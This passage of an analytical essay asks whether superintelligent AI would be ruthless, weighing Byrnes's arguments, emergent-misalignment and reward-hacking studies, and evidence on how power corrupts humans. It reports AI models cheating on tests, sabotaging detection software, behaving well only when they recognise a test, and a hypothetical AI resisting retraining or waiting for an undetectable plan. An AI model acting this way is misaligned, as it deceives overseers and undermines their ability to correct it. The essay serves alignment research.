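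This is a problem for the existence proof as well as for the engineering. In the discussion of his 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes grants that humans might need to grow up in a human body and community to become nice, which he thinks would be infeasible to arrange for an AI. He therefore calls the human example "highly suggestive but not an airtight proof" that a solution exists.

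### Byrnes's argument that superintelligence will be ruthless

Language models have neither human brains nor human drives. They get most of their abilities from imitative learning, which in their case means predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it by people. Yet they are usually polite and helpful, and in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) Byrnes finds it implausible that this is only a front for scheming. He still expects superintelligence to be a "ruthless sociopath", by which he means that it would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its ends, and wouldn't care who lived or died. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* gives his reasons, which go roughly as follows:

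1. An AI that can build companies or invent new sciences is finding actions that it would almost never hit on by chance. Something must explain how it finds them.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates people who know what to do, or it is a consequentialist agent, which searches for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants.
3. An imitator picks up human restraint along with human skills, because the people it imitates are mostly not ruthless.
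4. An imitator can't get far beyond what humans have already worked out, so it can't become superintelligent.
5. An agent that searches can get far beyond that, but it is ruthless by default.
6. So superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

The claim that search is ruthless by default comes partly from experience. Engineers who built reinforcement learning systems before language models became dominant often found that the systems exploited any loophole in their instructions. An agent with the objective of making a man happy looks for whatever is most likely to achieve that, which might be drugging him. Similarly, an objective of not lying turns into one of not getting caught. Byrnes thinks human brains also work by search, and that people are mostly not ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts. So he thinks intelligence doesn't require ruthlessness,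 but that nobody yet knows how to build a powerful searching agent without it.

When a commenter asked how he knew there were only two explanations, Byrnes replied that if another approach plausibly led to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. This is decent evidence against an unknown third method. But developers already combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so his argument depends on which of the two has more influence on the resulting system.

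Another commenter pointed out that a searching agent scores its plans using concepts it has learned, which could include loyalty and keeping promises. It would then search for ways to be loyal. The commenter also noted that a thorough search may find plans that score highly for loyalty without being loyal. But an agent that was repeatedly misled by flaws in its own model of the world would also be bad at its job. Developers will have to reduce that weakness to make useful agents, and their methods might help with loyalty too.

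### Would good character survive more training?

Byrnes illustrates what he thinks imitation can't do by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone giving them the answers, but Byrnes thinks today's models couldn't do the same. They would have to keep learning from their own ideas, with some way to decide which ones to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up. If they tested ideas against some objective, he expects that objective would gradually replace human text as the main influence on them, and they would become ruthless in pursuing it.

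Victor Levoso objected that humans did invent writing and science, so a perfect imitator of humans would invent them too. If language models in the box would not, the reason is that they imitate humans badly, not that imitation itself is limited. A better imitator might learn how people make discoveries and also retain human restraint. Levoso also thought optimists would expect a model built on human imitation to keep human-like goals even as further training made it more of a consequentialist agent.

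Byrnes answered that models can imitate a man before and after he spends a month learning a new branch of mathematics, but not the process that changed him. A model that read the diaries of 1,000 people studying the subject would learn the subject and the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to work out a subject that nobody had invented. Levoso was arguing partly on the optimists' behalf. He himself guessed that developers could probably get models to make progress in the box, but that the developers would accidentally make them ruthless unless they were very skilled or very lucky.

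Another critic put the chance of ending up with "nice AIs" above 50 percent, because developers can continue character training, which teaches a model how to behave and what to care about. Suppose that in each period a model learns as much from its own discoveries as it originally learned from human text. After 99 periods, the human text would make up only 1 percent of what it had learned from. But if developers devoted a tenth of each period's training to character, character training's share would never fall below about 10 percent. The critic added that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often reinforces those values.

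This is a good reply to the worry about dilution, and it doesn't require anyone to leave the box sealed. But a tenth of the training may not have a tenth of the influence. If lessons about honesty lowered a model's score on the other nine-tenths, the model could learn to be honest only during those lessons.

A third reply is that developers can use a mixture of rewards, including some from other AIs that look for deception. Evolution arguably did something similar, since people wanted allies they could trust and most people became fairly trustworthy. Whether this makes an AI sincere depends on what it can get away with. Suppose that cheating on a task earns 1 extra point if nobody notices and loses 9 if somebody does. If the chance of getting caught is p, the expected gain is

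(1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p.

Cheating raises a model's expected score whenever p is below 10 percent. A model that always cheats will do badly if the checks are good on average, but the model that scores highest cheats only when it can tell that the risk is low.

Byrnes argues more generally that a sufficiently clever ruthless agent can do whatever an honest agent does to succeed, for as long as doing so serves its goals. His critic replied that keeping up a false story is hard work, and that people who exploit their friends end up with worse friends. Byrnes thinks lying tires most people for emotional reasons, and points out that we easily switch between discussing a television character and discussing the actor. The critic also expected overseers to be able to look inside an AI and test it in ways that nobody can test a friend. That would be an advantage over evolution, but Byrnes warns that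 training a model against whatever tool detects its bad thoughts may teach it to hide them.

### Mathematics beyond the human record

About three months after Byrnes published his essay, AI systems began solving well-known open problems in mathematics. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by showing that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down, according to the company's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this took its agents about 88 hours. In October the company released another 706 results at once, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician in that title, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with Claude, Anthropic's model. In December OpenAI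 argued in six papers that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, is false. It also released a computer-readable proof of one counterexample, which the proof checker accepted, according to a public build report cited in GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

In his essay, Byrnes wrote that models that get their abilities from imitation will never be able to figure things out far beyond their human training data. In mathematics, language models have now done so by any ordinary standard. This doesn't refute his claim about the sealed box, because the models started with centuries of human mathematics and had only months to build on it. People also helped with some of the work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search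 himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

The implications of these results for kindness depend on how the companies trained the models. If the ability came mostly from imitation, then imitation can go much further than Byrnes thought, and we have less reason to expect superintelligence to need ruthless search. If it came mostly from reinforcement learning, then his belief that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation is out of date, at least for mathematics. That would be unsurprising, because a computer can check proofs and reward the model for correct ones. We would then want to know whether so much reinforcement learning made the models ruthless.

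OpenAI hasn't given outsiders enough information to tell. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October results, gives ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate of the computing power used, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but it does not describe the training. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on the fluid problem with Alpöge, asked whether the model had trained on their sessions with OpenAI's coding tool. Willison quotes him as saying he got no answer. If the model had trained on those sessions, its solution to the fluid problem might have drawn on unpublished human ideas, but that could hardly explain hundreds of results on other problems.

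We can't judge character from the proofs, since a kind mathematician and a ruthless one could write the same proof. As Williams recalls, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Claude helped prove the hypothesis without doing this, but it couldn't have done it anyway, so we can't tell from this whether it would refuse.

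Byrnes has said what would make him doubt his theory. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a language model from scratch by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, without imitation, and the result wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model stayed decent after so much of this training that its reasoning no longer looked like any human language. And he might be confused if models started finding answers that versions trained only by imitation had essentially no chance of producing. The mathematical results may be getting close to this last case, but only the companies could check.

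Publicly available models provide some evidence. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* notes that Claude has become smarter and kept a somewhat similar personality after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Its author still doubts that this will continue up to superintelligence, because the training differs so much from the way a person learns.

### How developers give a model its character

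A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a saint's diary or a murderer's confession equally well. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further to respond as one character. According to Anthropic researchers' persona selection model (2026), a language model learns from human text to play a huge number of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* compares AI companies to employers hiring a whole future workforce from a range of personalities far more varied than humanity has ever had.

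Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have in Claude's constitution, a long document it published in January 2026 and uses in training. It wants Claude to be honest and to care about the people it deals with and about the world, rather than simply obey. One reason is that an AI without values of its own would have nothing to hold it back if it ever stopped obeying. Another is that people have a lot of experience with human-like minds and almost none with other kinds, so Anthropic is wary of straying further from the human example than it has to. This second reason is close to the argument from kind humans. But Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its broader ethics, because the training may have failed in ways that neither Anthropic nor Claude can see.

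Researchers can partly check what training has done by looking inside a model. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery. By measuring these patterns, they could predict which data would strengthen these traits before training a model on it. Nobody can do this with a person. Still, the patterns show which character a model is currently playing, and a model that plays a kind character now may not do so in every situation.

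### Bad habits that spread

Some recent experiments show how easily the character can change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o only on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. When they then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code, about a fifth of its answers were seriously bad, such as recommending that AIs enslave humans or giving people dangerous advice. The researchers also kept the same code but changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples didn't turn bad in general.

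The persona account explains this well. Someone who secretly plants flaws in other people's software is probably malicious in other ways, and a model trained on human text has learned that. When developers reward it for acting like such a person, it takes on the rest of that person's character. An OpenAI team led by Miles Wang found support for this in 2025 by identifying a pattern inside affected models that was most active on text from morally dubious characters. They also undid most of the damage with a few hundred examples of good behavior.

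Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same thing in more realistic training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They told a model how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, and at the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent on longer tasks.

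The researchers could prevent most of this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model cheated just as much, but its other behavior stayed good. This counts against the view that reinforcement learning makes a model ruthless simply because it pursues a reward. The reward was the same with and without the explanation, but the explanation changed what kind of character would cheat in that situation. So at this level of training, what the model learned from humans still had a large effect on what reinforcement learning did to it, as Levoso's optimists would expect. Byrnes could reply that much more training would erode that influence.

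The experiments suggest that a model's kindness is unlike a person's. A programmer who cuts corners at work doesn't usually start recommending that machines enslave humanity, as the model did. A person's kindness is supported by inborn feelings and years of habits and relationships, but 6,000 bad examples were enough to change the model's conduct in general.

A model's conduct can also change without further training. Sumer Vaid reported in November 2026 that AI agents that rarely cheated when working alone did cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An agent that cheats on a task might still refuse to hurt anyone. But a developer who tested such agents only one at a time could easily conclude that they were honest. When companies run agents in teams, often of identical copies, one agent's lapse could spread to all the others.

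### An AI that cares about sentient life

All the methods so far try to make an AI care about humans by copying something from humans. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested another possibility in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about people, because the AI would be sentient itself. He cites human empathy for animals as a precedent. He thinks this empathy arises because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, which is the most efficient way. If so, an AI might develop empathy for the same reason, without a history of childcare or shared meals.

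Yudkowsky and Soares explain empathy in much the same way, and Byrnes's objection that such empathy fades unless an inborn drive sustains it applies here too. An AI also might not have much in common with us to base empathy on. It might be sentient but have nothing like pain, or it might not be sentient at all. And using oneself to understand others hasn't made people reliably kind to animals, including the pigs they farm.

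Even if the proposal worked, people might not like the result. Patel pointed out that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs. If there were a trillion AIs and 8 billion people, an AI that cared about each equally would give humans less than 1 percent of the weight. A perfectly benevolent AI might then decide that the land and energy people use would do more good elsewhere. Sutskever conceded that caring for sentient life may not be the best criterion, but thought it deserved consideration.

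### A well-behaved model as a second witness

The argument from kind humans assumes that kindness doesn't depend on living tissue. A language model that treats people well is some evidence for that assumption. It has no body, no relatives and no evolved drives, yet it can comfort a grieving widow or talk a teenager out of something dangerous, often better than a busy person would. Engineers made it on purpose, so if its conduct reflects real concern for people, it shows that people can build a kind machine of roughly human ability.

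Humans and parrots became helpful independently, so each is evidence that the other was not a fluke. A language model is not independent of humans in this way. It didn't live through a human history, but it learned its behavior from billions of pages written by people whose kindness came from families, friendships and norms. Its good behavior therefore shows that some of what human history produced can be passed on through text, but it doesn't show that a mind could become kind without that history.

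A model's good behavior is weaker evidence of good values than the same behavior would be in a person. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger makes a real sacrifice, and she has the same basic emotions as everyone else, so we have a fair idea of what it takes to make a person do that. A model gives up nothing when it is patient, and its developers rewarded it for seeming patient. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have good values or to behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. If a model of the second kind would slip up in 1 percent of tests, passing 300 tests in a row reduces the chance that the model is of that kind to about 5 percent. But if a model of that kind can always recognize a test, the chance stays at 50 percent however many tests the model passes. Today's models sometimes recognize tests, so the evidence from passing them falls somewhere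 between these two cases.

Looking inside models should help, and so should watching how they behave in teams, over long tasks and after further training. The best evidence that kindness doesn't need a human history would be a capable model that had never learned from human text and turned out to be decent anyway. Byrnes says this result would confuse him most, and no one has reported building such a model.

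## Do kind people stay kind when they gain power?

A developer who copied a kind person's character into a machine would be copying someone who has lived among people about as powerful as she is. In 2021 a commenter on the forum LessWrong, quoted in Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, offered the "pessimistic thought" that much human friendliness is a way of cooperating with people of similar power, and that it often breaks down when someone becomes far more powerful. If so, an AI that faithfully imitated ordinary human friendliness would become unfriendly as it gained power, even if nobody manipulated it and it never improved itself.

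No human has ever been able to take control of all humanity, so we can't learn from history how people would treat that opportunity. This undermines a reply an optimist might make, that an AI that took control would be imitating humans badly because no human has ever done so.

A simple model makes the objection more exact. Suppose that a woman could betray people who trust her and gain G by it. With probability p they catch her, and she pays a penalty L. She also has an inner aversion to betraying them, a, which may come from sympathy, pride or conscience, and which she feels whether or not anyone finds out. She refrains if

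G < pL + a.

Let the gain be 10 and the penalty 100. The table shows the total on the right-hand side, which has to exceed 10.

| | 20% chance of getting caught | 1% chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Aversion of 3** | 23: she refrains | 4: she betrays them |
| **Aversion of 12** | 32: she refrains | 13: she refrains |

Among equals, who have a fair chance of catching her, a woman with an aversion of 3 behaves the same as a woman with an aversion of 12. But the first is loyal only when the chance of getting caught is above 7 percent, while the second would be loyal even if nobody could catch her. The LessWrong commenter is in effect assuming that most people's aversion is closer to 3 than to 12.

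Power can change every term in the formula. Few people dare to investigate or punish a dictator, so p and L fall. G rises because there is more to take, and someone who wouldn't betray a friend for 10 might do it for 1,000. Power may also wear down the aversion itself. People usually mean this last effect when they say that power corrupts, and it is the hardest to measure.

### Leaders in the laboratory

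One way to measure inner aversion is to remove any chance of punishment and see what people do. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with business students in Switzerland in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In their first study, they randomly made 162 students leaders and another 316 their followers. Each leader made one anonymous decision about money. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 points and reduce the follower's payout by 60.

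Some leaders had three followers, and some had a fourth option, which gave the leader an extra 150 points and cost the followers 180. The researchers estimated that a leader with one follower and three options had a 39 percent chance of taking money at the follower's expense. The chance was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with the fourth option, and 78 percent with both.

This is weaker evidence that power corrupts than it looks, because the fourth option also tripled the most that a leader could gain. Some leaders who wouldn't hurt a follower for 50 points may have been willing to do it for 150, without caring any less about the follower. Adding followers kept the leader's gain the same but spread the loss over three people, so each lost 20 points instead of 60, which may have seemed less bad.

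The second study followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds. Before the students knew who would lead, they said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent chose the option that hurt the group. The researchers told everyone this result. They gave 72 leaders two more followers after the fifth round and the very selfish fourth option after the tenth. The other 96 kept one follower and three options.

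Most of the leaders had said that a responsible leader wouldn't take money at the group's expense. Among those whose power stayed low, 47 percent kept to this in all of the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. For leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of being selfish in every round of a stage rose from 20 to 25 percent when the extra followers arrived, a difference that could be random, and then to 39 percent when the larger prize gave them more to gain.

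Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty behaved better at the start, but gaining more power worsened their behavior about as much as everyone else's. The effect was larger in leaders with high testosterone.

Still, 13 of the 67 leaders who had rejected the selfish option before gaining power never took it, although they were anonymous and nobody could punish them. Each gave up about $20 by refusing. Their inner aversion was strong enough to resist that temptation, which is very small compared with the temptation of controlling a country.

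Bendahan and colleagues also offer a theory of why power might corrupt. In a simplified form of it, a leader who takes an amount x gets

lx − θ × max(x − n, 0),

where l is what each unit is worth to the leader, n is the most that the social norm allows, and θ is the inner cost of each unit beyond the norm. They assume that θ falls as power grows. Suppose that l is 5. If θ is 6, every unit beyond the norm leaves the leader worse off by 1, so the leader stops at the norm. If θ falls to 4, every such unit is worth 1, and the leader takes as much as possible. On this theory, a slight loss of feeling could turn a scrupulous leader into a thoroughly greedy one with nothing in between. The straight lines exaggerate how sudden the change would be, since most people would presumably feel worse about each further theft.

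The experiments don't show directly that θ falls, because a larger prize could produce the same behavior. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, which used a similar game and also looked at how leaders reasoned about moral problems. Leaders with more followers reasoned in a less principled way. This suggests that the leaders themselves changed, though a game lasting about an hour can't show whether the change would persist.

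### Does everyone respond to power in the same way?

Katherine DeCelles and her colleagues found that power affects people differently depending on their *moral identity*, psychologists' term for how central being a good person is to someone's sense of who they are. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), which combines a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, and people with a strong one acted less selfishly.

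In the experiment, students wrote about either an ordinary day or a time when they had power, then each took up to 10 points from a shared pool. After writing about an ordinary day, they took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. DeCelles and her colleagues attribute this difference to moral awareness. Feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity quicker to notice that a choice had a moral side, and made those with a weak one slower.

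This fits the view in *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a research review, that power frees people to express themselves, so its effects depend partly on the person. It may also be compatible with Bendahan's finding that honesty gave no protection, because someone can score as honest for disliking flattery and not caring for luxury, without morality being central to how she sees herself.

But asking people to remember having power is a form of priming, in which experimenters try to change behavior by bringing an idea to mind. Over a dozen projects have tried to reproduce priming effects in several laboratories at once, with almost no success. One of them, *Many Labs 3* (2016), retested a well-known finding that thinking about power makes people worse at taking someone else's perspective, and found no such effect.

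Lammers and colleagues defend the method. They found that recalling power affected confidence, disobedience and unethical behavior when the memory came easily, and they suggest that other researchers failed to find effects because their participants struggled to remember having power. That could explain some of the failures, but we can't learn much about dictators from an effect that disappears when a student has trouble thinking of an example. I put more weight on experiments like Bendahan's, which gave leaders actual control over other people's money.

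### Changed by power or drawn to it?

Most of the powerful people historians can study wanted power and beat rivals to get it. Suppose that 5 percent of people are ruthless and that ruthless people are ten times as likely as others to reach high office. About a third of high officials would then be ruthless, even if power never changed anyone. So a survey of rulers would make power look more corrupting than it is. Bendahan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their leaders at random.

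The distinction matters for AI because if engineers emulated the kind physicist and put the copy in charge of something important, she wouldn't have schemed her way there. The bad behavior of people who schemed for power is therefore only weak evidence about how she would behave. But if companies and armies give more control to whichever AIs are best at winning it, the same selection would apply to AIs.

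It can be hard to tell whether power changed a particular person. Many people who knew Mao Zedong as a young man thought he was a sincere idealist, but he later presided over a famine that killed tens of millions. Perhaps he cared about the peasants and then stopped, or perhaps he had never cared enough to give up anything important for them and nobody could tell until he ruled China. If power changed him, it could change a kind person too. If he had always been that way, some people might be safe with power, but we would have no reliable way to identify them beforehand.

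### Leopold in Belgium and in the Congo

Leopold II of Belgium comes close to a natural experiment, since he ruled two countries at once. He became king of the Belgians in 1865 and had to work with an elected parliament. During his reign Belgium restricted child labor and gave all adult men the vote, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes. From 1885 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, which had no parliament. His agents demanded quotas of rubber, and soldiers killed, tortured and mutilated people whose villages fell short. Nobody took a census, so estimates of the deaths range from about 1.5 million to more than 10 million.

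The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that the difference came from whose support Leopold needed. In Belgium he depended on a large part of the public, so it was in his interest to accept policies that benefited many people. In the Congo he depended on a few officials and soldiers, and could keep them loyal with a share of the profits. His conscience was the same in both places. In the model's terms, his inner aversion was small, and Belgium's institutions supplied almost all of his restraint.

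Racism is the obvious rival explanation, since Leopold's victims in the Congo were Africans he never met, in a country he never visited. Bueno de Mesquita doesn't think racism is enough to explain what happened. Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. He also needed only a small circle of supporters, and he stole billions of dollars while his people grew poorer. That supports the argument from institutions, but Mobutu killed far fewer people than Leopold did. Both explanations are probably partly right. Leopold could do what he liked because he answered to no one, and contempt for his victims affected what he was willing to do.

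Leopold is also weaker evidence that power corrupts than he seems. He wanted a profitable colony before he became king, so there is little sign that the Congo changed him. His conduct in Belgium doesn't show that he was ever kind, because ministers and parliament made most of the decisions there and he couldn't have plundered his subjects. His case shows that good conduct under constraint can be almost useless for predicting what someone will do without constraints, but it doesn't show what power would do to a kind person.

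### Rulers who held back

George Washington showed much more restraint toward fellow citizens who could have resisted him than toward enslaved people who couldn't. He could probably have held on to power twice, but he resigned command of the army in 1783, after it had won the war, and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms, though no law required it. But when he died, more than 300 enslaved people lived at Mount Vernon, 123 of whom he owned himself. In his last years he tried to recover Ona Judge, a young woman who had escaped from his household. His will freed the people he owned, to take effect after his wife's death.

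Giving up power isn't always a sign of kindness. The Roman general Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, then resigned as dictator around 79 BC, when he had finished what he wanted to do.

Restrained rulers who keep their power are closer to what the argument needs. Byrnes's example in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Singapore became rich and well run in that time, but Lee's government also held the opposition politician Chia Thye Poh for 23 years without trial. This was mild by the standards of men with as much power as Lee, but people hoping for a benevolent superintelligence want more than that.

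Chuck Feeney may be the best example of someone who stayed kind after gaining power, though his power was mostly money. He made a fortune from duty-free shops and in 1984 secretly transferred nearly all of it to a charitable foundation. No one would have blamed him for keeping the money, and he got almost no public credit for giving it up, because hardly anyone knew for 13 years. The foundation eventually gave away about $8 billion, and Feeney spent his old age in a rented apartment.

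Feeney's example also suggests how power could make kindness easier, because people's wants tend to level off. If the value of wealth grows with its natural logarithm, going from 1 percent of the world's resources to 2 percent is worth about 0.69, while going from 99 percent to 100 percent is worth only about 0.01. A ruler who valued wealth this way and already had 99 percent would need very little kindness to leave everyone else the rest. This reasoning fails for an agent whose wants don't level off, such as an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values the last 1 percent as much as any other. It also fails for people who want to be above others, since a rival with any wealth may bother them.

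Feeney seems to have been both powerful and genuinely kind. But everyone in these examples had something to fear. Washington could have lost a civil war, and many Roman emperors died by violence. Even the most powerful people in history have slept, fallen ill and relied on guards. So their conduct shows at most how people behave when punishment is unlikely, while a superintelligence might face no risk of punishment at all.

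### Animals and infants

Humans have nearly unlimited power over farm animals. Since the animals can't retaliate, p in the model is zero, and only people's inner aversion to harming them protects them.

Human kindness doesn't protect animals well. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them raised in crowded sheds or cages to make meat and eggs cheaper. This is the worst evidence against the human example, because people who are otherwise kind take part in it, not only tyrants. Gallup found in 2023 that only 4 percent of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1 percent vegan, and not all of them avoid meat for the animals' sake.

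The usual defense, that people don't hate farm animals and would rather not hurt them, seems true. In 2018 about 63 percent of Californian voters approved a law that requires more space for hens, pigs and calves, although most of them had presumably been buying the products it banned. They cared enough to vote for better treatment but not enough to pay for it individually at the supermarket. But people who worry about AI mostly expect it to want something else and to care about us too little to make a difference, rather than to hate us.

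A better defense is that we, unlike pigs, can explain what we want, make promises and ask for mercy, so a human-like AI might respond to us as people respond to each other. But enslaved people could do all of this too, and their owners mostly didn't listen.

Byrnes would design the detectors in a brain-like AI to respond to people but not to animals. He expects the AI to treat animals as well as people want it to, and he thinks people mostly want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice. This design would keep the AI from putting chickens' interests ahead of humans'. It would also make the AI's kindness to humans depend on a setting its makers chose, rather than on a general concern for those weaker than itself.

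Babies are as helpless as pigs, but people treat the two very differently. A newborn can't repay her parents or punish them, and for months she gives them little and disrupts their sleep. They feed her anyway, and most would risk their lives for her. Hamilton's rule explains why parents evolved to feel this devotion, but adoptive parents often feel it too.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, drew on this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He thinks AIs will become much smarter than people and that trying to keep them submissive won't work. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed giving AIs something like maternal instincts. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically. In terms of the model, his proposal is to make the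 inner aversion so large that nothing else matters. That is the right term to work on if people can't expect to catch or punish a superintelligence.

Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and agency, and babies don't have much of either. A baby can get her mother's attention by crying, but the mother decides what the baby eats and where she goes. Most parents expect to hand over control as their children grow up, whereas humans would never catch up with a superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, was more sympathetic to Hinton's idea, since he has long argued for building in fixed objectives that include empathy and submission to humans. But an AI with maternal instincts might not be submissive, because a good mother often refuses to do what her child wants.

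Real mothers' love is also less unconditional than the proposal suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has gathered evidence that human mothers may be more likely than other ape mothers to abandon a newborn when they lack help or food. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, parents left enormous numbers of babies at foundling homes, where many died. A mother's love is usually for her own child, and an AI that felt that way about its owner's family could be dangerous to everyone else.

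Even so, parents look after children much weaker than themselves for years with little hope of reward, which shows that power doesn't always destroy kindness. The contrast with how people treat pigs suggests that kindness depends on whether the weaker party evokes the stronger one's concern, and humans might not evoke it in a more powerful AI.

### Does virtue need a chance of getting caught?

Byrnes considers giving a brain-like AI two human-like drives. One is sympathy, which could work like a parent's care. The other is Approval Reward, the pleasure of being liked and admired. He relies on it to make the AI honest and respectful of other people's wishes, but it is less obvious that this drive would survive if the AI gained great power. He went back and forth on this problem for a long time, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents it as an argument between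 a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist offers a mechanism for the LessWrong commenter's objection, starting with the desire for prestige. A superintelligence that wanted humans to admire it could brainwash them into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. Honesty may be no safer. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something untrue, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He pictures this because it could happen. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could conceivably detect, so it would never picture being caught. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward is useful only for getting cooperation out of people with comparable power, who can catch and shame each other.

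The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues for their own sake. Some care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character they admire. Because the cartoon character isn't real, nobody tries to brainwash it into liking them. Byrnes also notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, which does annoy them, as long as he is confident that he is right. If he feared only disapproval, the disagreement would bother him more than the lie. He seems instead to fear failing to be the honest and accurate person he takes himself to be.

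The model counts fear of getting caught in the term pL and pride in the term a. The two can feel the same, but when p falls to zero, only pride remains. The optimist himself points out that an AI with only the fear would be very dangerous, because it would wait until it had a really good plan.

The pessimist's best reply is that a person's pride in honesty may last only because other people occasionally do catch her lying or praise her. People sometimes start behaving badly when they are cut off from others or have unchecked power over them. Suppose that a person's inner aversion to dishonesty starts at 12 and shrinks by a tenth each year that nobody catches or praises her. It is 10.8 after one year and about 9.7 after two, when it no longer outweighs a gain of 10. A ruler who behaved perfectly in his first year could then be dangerous by his third, even if his early good behavior was sincere.

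The optimist hopes that the need for topping-up comes from an adjustable feature of the brain, which engineers could set differently in an AI. The pessimist doubts it. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup. The pride he favors might survive because it starts from the AI's own dislike of confusion, which wouldn't go away when the AI became more powerful than everyone it talked to. But an AI could love finding out the truth and still see no reason to share it with people who could do nothing for it.

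### The part that institutions play

If inner aversion is often as small as Leopold's, much of what looks like human goodness must come from something else. Suppose that 60 of a bank's 100 tellers have an aversion of 3 and the other 40 have an aversion of 12, with the same gain and penalty as before. If the bank's auditors would catch a fifth of thefts, no teller steals. If they would catch only 1 percent, the 60 tellers with the lower aversion steal. A customer who had seen the bank only under the stricter auditing might conclude that all 100 tellers were honest.

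In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate important tasks to other people, but don't bind AI systems in the same way. They add that AIs work too fast, on too large a scale and too opaquely for people to supervise them easily. A bank that replaced its tellers with an AI modeled on an honest teller would therefore lose some of the safeguards that made it safe to trust the teller.

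Developers could try to put an AI under the kind of checks a bank uses on its tellers. They can test and inspect an AI in ways that no employer can test a teller, which should raise p, the chance of catching it. But Voudouris and colleagues note that the people doing the checking have biases, disagree about values, run out of attention, and can't always tell whether expert-level work is correct. That last limit alone could lower p again as AI improves.

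It is also unclear what the penalty for an AI would be. A teller fears prison and the loss of her career, but an AI faces neither. Threatening to retrain it would deter only an AI that wanted to keep its present goals, and such an AI would also have a reason to stop people from retraining it.

Institutions can change what people want as well as restrain selfish behavior. A woman who has worked for years under fair rules may come to dislike breaking them, and would keep following them for a while if the auditors left. The honest teller's aversion of 12 may come partly from working at the bank, just as a kind person's concern for strangers comes partly from her upbringing.

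### King Lear's daughters

Before handing an AI great power, its makers would like to know how large its inner aversion is. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky explains why they may not be able to find out. Developers want to know how an AI will behave once it has power over them, but they can only observe it while they are still in charge. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the Shakespeare play in which Lear divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him and who turn on him once he has given up the throne.

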